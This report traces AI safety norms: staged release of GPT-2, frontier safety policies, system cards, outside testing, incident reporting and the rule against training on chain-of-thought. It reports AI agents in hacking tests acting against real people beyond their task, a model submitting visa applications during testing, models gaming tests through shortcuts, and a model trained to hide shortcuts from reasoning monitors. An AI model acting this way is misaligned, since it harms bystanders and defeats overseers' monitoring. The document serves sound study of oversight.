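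Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face held back its larger model until OpenAI released one. AI21 did the same out of respect for colleagues, although it thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated. This is close to what Bicchieri means by following a norm, since AI21 acted on what others expected rather than on its own view of the danger. Companies also found it easier than universities to hold back, because their managers can stop a release and their public relations staff worry about headlines.

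Shevlane calls the result a partial success, and estimates that someone with bad intentions would have had to wait four to seven months to download a comparable model. It's unclear what the delay achieved. MIT Technology Review reported that by August OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, but the risk may have been small or misuse may have been hard to spot. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment", while other researchers said the copies had made it pointless.

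### What did researchers object to?

Between 2019 and 2021, Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community about GPT-2 and two later attempts to account for risk when sharing research, including ethics rules at conferences. The interviews are good evidence of how people reasoned, but not of how common each line of reasoning was.

Some researchers thought knowledge was nearly always good for society. The most senior researcher at one large industry laboratory could not think of a model that would do more harm than good. Shevlane replies that a trained model is a tool as well as a piece of knowledge. Anyone can use it to write propaganda, even though its makers often can't explain how it works.

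Others accepted the danger but felt powerless to prevent it. A doctoral student in Canada expected his own work to be harmful, but said that somebody else would do it if he stopped. This belief can be self-fulfilling. If enough people hold back only when they expect others to, restraint will fail once they are convinced it is hopeless. Several interviewees also said that governments, not scientists, should deal with misuse.

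A third complaint was about OpenAI's motives. It had briefed journalists before it briefed other researchers, and it was looking for investors at the time. Calling a model dangerously good is also a way of boasting about it, so many researchers took the warning as publicity.

The strongest objection was that outsiders could not study the model. OpenAI named only four outside research groups as partners. The Grover team had also asked for access, but OpenAI offered it only remote use of a smaller version, with no control over how the model chose its words. The team decided it could not do its research that way and built its own model, which proved good at both writing and detecting fake news. The Brown students also began their copy after failing to get access, so OpenAI's restrictions gave some researchers a reason to undermine its plan by building their own models.

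That doesn't show open release would have been safer. One researcher told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced good defences against nuclear weapons. A fake-text detector helps only if websites use it and writers can't easily evade it. But a laboratory that withholds a model for fear of misuse still needs someone to find out how serious the danger is, and many more people outside the laboratory than inside it are able to do that.

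### Who can check a model that nobody can download?

In 2020, OpenAI took a middle course between releasing GPT-3 and withholding it by letting users send requests over the internet to a copy on its own computers. The company could vet developers, watch for misuse and cut off anyone who broke its rules, none of which is possible once people have downloaded a model. Training GPT-3 also took over 100 times as much computing power as GPT-2, so a student with free computing credits could no longer reproduce the model.

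Restricted access has since become common for the strongest models, and some developers now also delay their release or limit who may use them. In his second essay on pacing, in November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Holding back is easier for a frontier developer now than it was for OpenAI in 2019, because only a few rivals could build an equivalent model. It may also benefit the business, since keeping a model on the company's own computers protects trade secrets whether or not the model is dangerous. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether safety or business interests matter more to the company.

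The drawback is that a developer can publish a system card for a model that hardly anyone else can test. Readers then have to take its safety claims on trust, which conflicts with another of Merton's four norms, organised scepticism. Even people who can send the model requests see only its answers, not its internal workings, and they may not know whether they are testing the version the developer tested. In 2019 researchers who disliked such limits could build their own GPT-2, but most now have to ask the developer for access.

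A developer could let vetted checkers, as in Navaie's proposed code, or outside evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei has offered, look for faults in its claims without releasing a hazardous model. But if the developer chooses the checkers and can end their access, they have a reason to understate the faults they find, as the auditors in Gujarat did when the factories were paying them.

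## Which safety norms does AI have now, and how firm are they?

A frontier developer can do five things so that others don't have to take its safety claims entirely on trust: publish a frontier safety policy, test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, publish a system card with the model, let outsiders run their own tests, and report incidents. Most of the leading American developers have endorsed all five at some point. But endorsement is the weakest sign of a norm, and the five practices differ widely in who follows them, who would notice a lapse, and what consequences a lapse would have.

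| Practice | Who does it | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a frontier safety policy | Twelve developers by December 2025 | California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office | A fine under either law |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Most of those twelve, by their own account | Usually only the developer, though the AI Office receives a report | Criticism if someone leaks it, or a fine if the developer broke its own policy or EU law |
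| Publishing a system card with the model | The leading American developers, sometimes late | Anyone can see whether it exists, but few can check its contents | Only criticism until 2026, and now a fine in California |
| Allowing outside tests | Several leading developers, for some models | Nobody in Britain or the United States | Little, except under EU law |
| Reporting incidents | Several developers and one government tester in 2026 | California's emergency services office and the AI Office | A fine, if anyone finds out |

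California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which take in $1 million in less than a day. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the Act.

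### From one company's policy to a legal duty

METR proposed the frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The British government encouraged other companies to publish theirs before its summit at Bletchley Park, partly so that they could learn from one another, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

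Later that May, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies jointly promised to publish such a policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined afterwards. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published policies in the first ten days of February 2025, much as research teams rushed to register trials just before the medical editors' deadline. By December 2025, METR counted twelve policies, all from companies that had made the Seoul promise. By that count, the other eight signatories were ten months late, and they do not appear to have lost anything as a result.

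METR also compared what the twelve policies contained.

| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model's weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
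| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Only six policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, contain all nine elements. When METR first compared policies, in August 2024, there were three to study, and all of them had thresholds. So more companies now publish a policy than fix in advance what would stop a release. The full marks for oversight are also less impressive than they look, because METR counted companies' stated intentions. METR invented this kind of policy and is hardly a neutral judge of its success, but anyone can check its counts against the published documents.

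Even companies that set thresholds in the same kind of document may define them differently. OpenAI asks whether a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon more than the tools available in 2021 would. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's product already gives the same help, a new model could arguably cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words, while xAI relies heavily on numerical test scores.

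In 2025 the frontier safety policy became part of the EU's Code and SB 53. Signatories of the Code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the definition quoted in METR (2025) describes as going "beyond best practice". So if one developer finds a better way to test for weapons skills, the others may have to match it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep up with each other in this way, because each chooses its own thresholds.

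California's SB 53 made companies' promises to follow their own safety policies legally binding. But a company can lower its legal risk by promising less or wording its policy vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its policy required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the policy's wording was ambiguous.

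Nobody seems to have published a newer count than METR's, but during 2026 the policies had to cover more than a model's release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A policy that applied only at release would not have covered those weeks. Under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code, developers are now expected to plan for and report on the risks of using their own models internally.

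The legal duty also makes the norm harder to observe. Before 2026, a company that published a policy was at least partly responding to what governments, researchers and rivals expected of it. The law now requires large developers in California to publish one, so a published policy no longer shows much about what developers expect of each other.

### Do companies keep their promises?

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on topics such as security, external testing and public reporting. By the following summer, 16 companies had made them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric for each commitment.

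OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score on that promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

A company that guards its weights well but tells nobody would also get zero, and companies have decent reasons not to reveal their security measures to potential attackers. The scores therefore measure public evidence of compliance and probably understate compliance itself. The lack of evidence is still a problem, because each company in the publishing game acted on its estimate of what the other would do, and a company can't raise that estimate by keeping its promises in secret.

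The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere produce, has scored developers three times on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. In the third edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Changes in method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and some disclosed things they had never published before. For 2025 they rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so a developer that changed nothing could have seen its score drop. Many of the questions, such as those about training data, computing power or how people use a model, have little to do with safety. The more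 useful finding is that the members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have no particular reason to earn a high one. We would expect this result if a norm set a minimum and nobody rewarded companies for exceeding it.

### What happens when a system card is late?

Three releases in 2025 tested the practice of publishing system cards. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available on 25 March and called experimental. Google published a model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. Critics complained that the card was short and left out important safety details. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google denied it.

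In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model and so did not need one.

On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, which it presented as the most capable model in the world, also without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI by name, and some called the omission reckless or irresponsible. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. The company did not obviously suffer in the meantime. On 14 July the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

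The reaction to Grok 4 is some of the best evidence that AI has a safety norm of its own. Engineers publicly rebuked a rival, whereas few staff in the Indian intensive care unit reminded a colleague to wash their hands, although it is easier to rebuke a competitor than a senior colleague. Google and OpenAI also seem to have accepted the norm, because they sought exemptions from it, and people who do that usually accept that there is a rule. Google presented its model as experimental, and OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as too ordinary to need a system card. Neither company argued that the cards were a waste of time.

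The norm of publishing a model card at release had no penalty until SB 53 added a small one. The law requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the model's release, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks. A developer that publishes three or six weeks late could now be fined. It is harder to penalise one that publishes on time but says little. The trial register had the same problem with teams that described what they would measure only as a vague "clinical response".

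### Who can tell whether the tests were any good?

The gap between what developers do and what outsiders can observe is probably widest for testing before release. System cards report the results, but readers cannot see how long the testers had or how hard they tried. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. The public learned of the change only because people involved had talked to a journalist.

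The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models since 2023, giving an outside second opinion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They also point out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

Even developers willing to share models with AISI before release can stop doing so. Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, which emerged when lawmakers criticised the company over the model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before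 release. By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the *Telegraph*.

The episode shows that outside testing was only weakly established. One government request was enough to interrupt it, and AISI had no right to insist. The companies may still have been interested in outside testing, since the government that asked them to hold back had a great deal of power over them.

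Six companies promised under the White House accord to hire outside auditors, who could eventually do some of the same work. In early December the companies also promised to set up internal safety teams and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, which is also the deadline for hiring the auditors. But Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and still give the auditor nothing to examine until spring.

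The auditors' level of access will matter more than when they start. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a trade-off between assurance and secrecy. An auditor who can read a company's code, logs and test results gives better assurance, but each extra person with access makes it more likely that secrets will leak. Using the company's own staff reduces that risk but makes the audit less independent.

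### Who reports incidents?

Public incident reports became much more common in 2026, and one came from a tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI). In August it disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most testing at the end of September. It restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI published these details in the hope that others doing similar work could use them. Nuclear companies do roughly the same through INPO, but in private.

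A government body risks less by being candid than a company with customers does. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the first "action" by the White House's AI task force. If an incident draws government attention to one company, the next may take more care with its models, or it may become more selective about whom it tells when something goes wrong.

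The legal duties allow the second response. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Signatories of the EU's Code have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. But most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a model filling in visa forms would probably not count as one.

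Outsiders can't tell what share of incidents developers report, because they don't know how many there are. Several of the year's incidents affected other people's computers or government websites, and the victims could have noticed those themselves. When an incident stays inside a company, employees may be the only people able to report it.

### What did the agreements of late 2026 add?

On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It argues that AI has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, particularly because dangers now appear while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work out best practice with developers and hopes this might later inform formal technical standards, but it is not trying to make anything compulsory.

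There is no agreed criterion yet that a developer could fail. That is a reasonable place to start, and engineers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can help to write one because they have tested many companies' models and know what goes wrong. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of similar institutes, with members including Kenya and Japan, finished its first guidance on testing in July. The anaesthetists' standards also began as a description of what careful practitioners already did. They became binding when an insurer, a professional society and the courts adopted them, but no equivalent bodies have adopted AISI's work so far.

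The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are less like a safety criterion. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions of international affairs, developed the text with them confidentially. Contributors came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

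The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) lists all ten principles, and none is testable as written. The principle that AI is "an essential engine of human progress" is an opinion that no company could violate. Two others are that AI can and should create fulfilling work and widen access to education. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" does not specify how much caution is needed. The principle closest to a safety criterion is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", but every developer already believes that its models are safe enough to release.

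Some of the principles could become criteria with a little work. One is that human accountability must survive "where stakes are ultimate". A testable version might be that no AI system may shut down part of a power grid unless a named person has approved the shutdown. An inspector could check for the name, but getting every company to agree to this version would be much harder than getting them to agree to the original.

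The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles are meant to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. Shared values can help create a norm, as they did in Henry Dunant's campaign to protect the wounded. But most of the companies involved had already endorsed more demanding commitments in Seoul, so the principles do little to change what one developer can expect of another. Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argued in response to the principles that companies cannot go on as if the decision were theirs.

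The White House accord is easier to check than anything agreed at Dumfries House, because a company either has or has not hired an auditor by 31 December. But the accord does not specify what the auditor must examine or what result would be bad enough to delay a release. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed the deadlines.

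### Should the law wait for practice to mature?

A House of Commons committee thinks voluntary practice has reached its limits. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) praises AISI's work but identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, one of which is that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI judges a model dangerous and the developer judges it safe.

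Tests and audits protect the public only if someone can act on a bad result, and in Britain that is still the developer. The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. Its proposals include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The interruption to AISI's testing in September supports the committee's point about access.

The case for patience is that a law can lock in the wrong practice. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. The NIH's slow revision of its recombinant DNA guidelines gives some support to the concern about acting too early.

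Singer and colleagues favor the approach in California's SB 53, under which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, public bodies check the claims, and legislators learn from the results. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Since working on their report, one of the writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

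Their argument is a good reason not to write a particular biology test into a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave developers' claims unchecked, because an inspector with a right of access can use whichever test is best at the time. Waiting also assumes that practice will eventually settle. Anaesthetists in 1986 could write down what careful colleagues did because operations had changed little from the year before, whereas AISI finds that new models keep outpacing the practices meant to contain them.

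The committee also acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the strongest models, outside the reach of British law. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but developers might then release their models there late or not at all, and anyone could still download a Chinese model with published weights.

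## How did one AI research finding become a norm, and how well is it kept?

Most of the practices in the last section began as policy proposals or promises to governments. Another AI norm began with a research result, and no law requires it. The strongest models write out their reasoning step by step, in a text called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. Many researchers at the leading companies think developers should not reward or penalise the contents of this text during training, because such pressure can make it a less reliable guide to what the model does.

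The idea went from an experiment to a published industry recommendation in about ten months. Three large developers have since disclosed that they broke the rule by accident.

### From an experiment to an industry recommendation

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good results on tasks. A model sometimes earns the reward through a shortcut, such as getting a faulty program to pass its tests without repairing it. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published a study in which an older model, GPT-4o, read a more advanced model's reasoning on coding tasks. GPT-4o was much better at catching shortcuts than a monitor that saw only the advanced model's actions and answers. The researchers warned developers against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning itself.

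People who work on AI safety soon had a stricter version of this advice and a nickname for the practice. The May 2025 forum post *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* uses the nickname and quotes the warning "Never do that."

In July, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made the case to the whole field in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Of the 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The others' employers included Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute, universities, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything. But they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of DeepMind, Shane Legg. Researchers at each company could now see that senior people at its rivals shared their concern.

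Rather than propose a ban, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to develop standard measures of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, report the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the reasoning became less informative during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But if grading the reasoning made a model behave much better and only slightly harder to monitor, a developer might accept the trade. The paper made no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users could spot problems in it, but companies might then want to train it to look respectable.

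On 27 January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief with similar advice, which it called "industry norms". One was that developers should prefer, "all else equal", not to train a model's reasoning to "look nice". The endorsement now came from an industry body as well as from individuals, and the body's members include Microsoft, which had nobody on the joint paper. But according to the brief, future research might show that grading the reasoning is the right approach. A company that deliberately graded its model's reasoning could therefore quote the brief in its defence. So the rule that researchers repeat to one another is much stricter than the one their employers have jointly endorsed.

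In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026), OpenAI also refers to its own "ongoing commitment" not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. Korbak, who was at the UK institute when the joint paper came out, co-wrote the post.

With the post, OpenAI released more than 13,000 test tasks that measure whether a model can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. None of the frontier models it tested followed these instructions more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI finds the low scores reassuring, since a model that struggles to change its reasoning on request may also struggle to disguise it. It promised to report this score in its system cards, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking, along with a measure of how easy the reasoning is to monitor.

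Because the tests are public, outsiders can run them on other companies' models. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the tests did not yet exist. But the tests cannot show whether a developer graded the reasoning during training. For that, outsiders depend on what the developer finds in its records and chooses to publish.

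### Anthropic's repeated error

In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the model's reasoning. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, reported a lapse in the training of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the system that assigned rewards in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was confined to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of problems in science and engineering.

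The sharpest criticism came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), co-written by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, points out that this was not the first time. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4 had also been affected, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether avoiding this was a priority. Anthropic disclosed that case in a pilot risk report (2025), with help from METR.

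Greenblatt and his co-author argue that someone could easily have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward system received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that all 100 examples would look clean is about one in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). The smaller error would have been much harder to find, because 100 examples would have included an affected one at most 1% of the time. They estimate that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable system for preventing such errors would have taken a couple of weeks' work. They can only guess why Anthropic did not have one, but suggest that many teams may have been building training tasks in parallel with nobody responsible for checking all of them.

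One reader replied that the error probably did no harm, since a model earns reward on tasks like these for finishing the job, regardless of its reasoning. Another answered that a grader could easily mark a model down for writing that it intended to cheat, even if told only to judge whether the job was done. Anthropic's later figures partly support the first reader. The exposure affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Claude Opus 4.8, yet the company found no significant change in how well the newer model hid misbehaviour in tests or in how easy its reasoning was to monitor. The two models presumably differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

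The critics acknowledge that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, and they think it takes more care over the precautions it does rely on. They worry more about what the error implies for the future, when developers will hand more of the work of building AI to AI systems and people will have less time to check it.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

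The same critique praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built an automatic system to look for it, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made the mistake too. Some of the language models it used as graders could read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts.

Before publishing its analysis, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two main pieces of evidence that the damage was small. First, the graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning. Second, OpenAI's measure of how easy the reasoning is to monitor stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained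 GPT-5.4 Instant, a smaller part of the family, without the error, and the measure did not change. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its remaining doubt was about rare events. Suppose a model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 attempts in every million (1.5% × 0.1%), too few to show up in the averages OpenAI checked. But training runs are so large that even this might teach a model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

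Outsiders could reduce this doubt if they knew how much training the models had received, but OpenAI treats the figure as a trade secret. Redwood thinks the analysis would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence to look good.

### An accident that supports the rule

Google made its disclosure in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. They gave it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anca Dragan also co-wrote the joint paper.

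Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage that Cheng quotes. The run was small and was not part of any product. Google went back to it to estimate the effect of grading the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

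In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty probably caused the difference, although Google compared only two runs.

Google found a large effect where Anthropic and OpenAI found almost none, probably because Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which Google also measured. The other two companies' graders were given the reasoning in a small part of training and were mostly judging something else. If this explanation is right, the harm from an accident depends on what the grader penalizes as well as how often it is given the reasoning, so the percentage of episodes affected is a poor measure of how serious a lapse was.

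### Do the lapses count for or against the norm?

Endorsement, the first of the four signs, is strong at the largest American companies, though the Forum's version of the norm has a broad exception. Compliance also looks high. By their own figures, Anthropic kept the rule in about 92% of episodes for the affected models and OpenAI in at least 98% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, far above the rate of hand washing in the Indian intensive care unit. But the comparison makes the companies look better than it should, because a nurse has to remember each time, while a training system does whatever engineers have set it up to do. One mistake in the set-up can therefore go on for months.

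Colleagues also objected, which is better evidence that they expected the rule to be kept. However, Greenblatt and another member of Redwood's staff had co-written the joint paper, so the complaint came from people who had helped write the rule. They could also object only to what the companies had told them. Anthropic received some public criticism, but none of the three companies seems to have lost a customer or delayed a release over it.

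The disclosures may be a sign that the norm is working. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered these errors, so the companies could have kept quiet. They reported them as mistakes, which people rarely do when they break a rule they don't accept, and OpenAI searched for its own errors. Redwood criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI but also thanked them for their openness, presumably because a company that expects only blame will be slower to disclose its next mistake. INPO keeps its inspection reports private for much the same reason.

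On the other reading, a company that breaks the same rule three times has no reliable way of keeping it. After Anthropic found the first error in Opus 4.6, it had an obvious reason to check its whole training system, and a thorough check would probably have found the second error.

Both readings are largely right. The disclosures are good evidence that researchers at these companies expect the rule to be kept, and the lapses show that the companies had not given anyone the means to ensure that it was. Bicchieri's definition allows for a norm that people often break, and here they broke it through carelessness rather than because they had stopped believing in it. Carelessness is also easier to fix than a loss of belief. OpenAI now has its automatic search, and Anthropic had greatly reduced the exposure by Opus 4.8.

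Companies have not yet had to follow the norm in a hard case. Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that their errors had probably done little damage to the models they had released, and Google's affected a model that nobody used. A company might behave differently if it found, a week before a major release, that its new model's reasoning had become misleading and that the only remedy was to retrain it. Companies also have little incentive to look for errors, because a developer that never searches its records has nothing to disclose and will appear to have a cleaner history than OpenAI.

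### Could the norm outlast today's training methods?

The rule matters because current models have to write down long chains of reasoning. They use the text as memory and cannot carry out many steps in a row without it. Researchers are experimenting with designs that do more of this work internally, as numbers that people can't read. A developer that adopted such a design could follow the rule perfectly and still have hardly any reasoning left to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum recommends designs that need written reasoning until other ways of inspecting a model give as much insight. But this advice, too, applies only "all else equal", and developers would be strongly tempted by a design that made models much more capable.

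Ordinary training could have a similar effect. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models rewarded only for results drifted from readable English. Developers also train models to give answers that people like, which can affect how the models write their reasoning, since the same network produces both. Greenblatt suspects that this effect has done more than the accidents to make Anthropic's models less forthcoming. Redwood Research adds that new models may learn bad habits from training on older models' writing. It warns campaigners and companies against focusing too much on the single error of grading the reasoning.

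So a developer could follow the rule and still lose what it is meant to protect. The joint paper's first request, for standard measures of how informative the reasoning is, serves the rule's purpose more directly, because a developer would have to report a fall in such a measure whatever the cause.

The rule could also become too strict. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some ways of grading a model's reasoning would make it safer, and they fear that an unconditional promise would stop developers from finding out. Cardiologists could test beta-blockers only because some doctors were not yet prescribing them. Developers can avoid this problem more easily by running the experiment on small models that they never release. Google's accident produced useful evidence in this way.

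Some developers have never endorsed the norm. Nobody from xAI or a Chinese developer co-wrote the joint paper, these companies are not members of the Forum, and none of them appears to have made a similar promise on its own. In January 2025, two months before OpenAI's warning, the Chinese developer DeepSeek openly described rewarding its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language to make it easier to read. The goal was reasonable, and DeepSeek broke no rule it had accepted. If DeepSeek or xAI grades its models' reasoning today, outsiders will probably learn of it only if the company discloses it.

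## Why do some agreed criteria never become practice?

Some safety criteria never become norms, because colleagues never come to expect the practice of one another. Others become norms and then decay, as people see colleagues skip the practice and nothing bad happen. From outside, both can look like a published rule that few people follow, but the remedies differ. Somebody needs a reason to start a practice that never took hold, whereas saving a decaying one depends on somebody noticing the decline while most people still comply.

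### A checklist that nearly every hospital said it used

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Staff are supposed to go through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) studied eight hospitals, from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients who had operations before staff began using the list with 3,955 who had them afterwards. Major complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to Harvard's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one-third* (2009). Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

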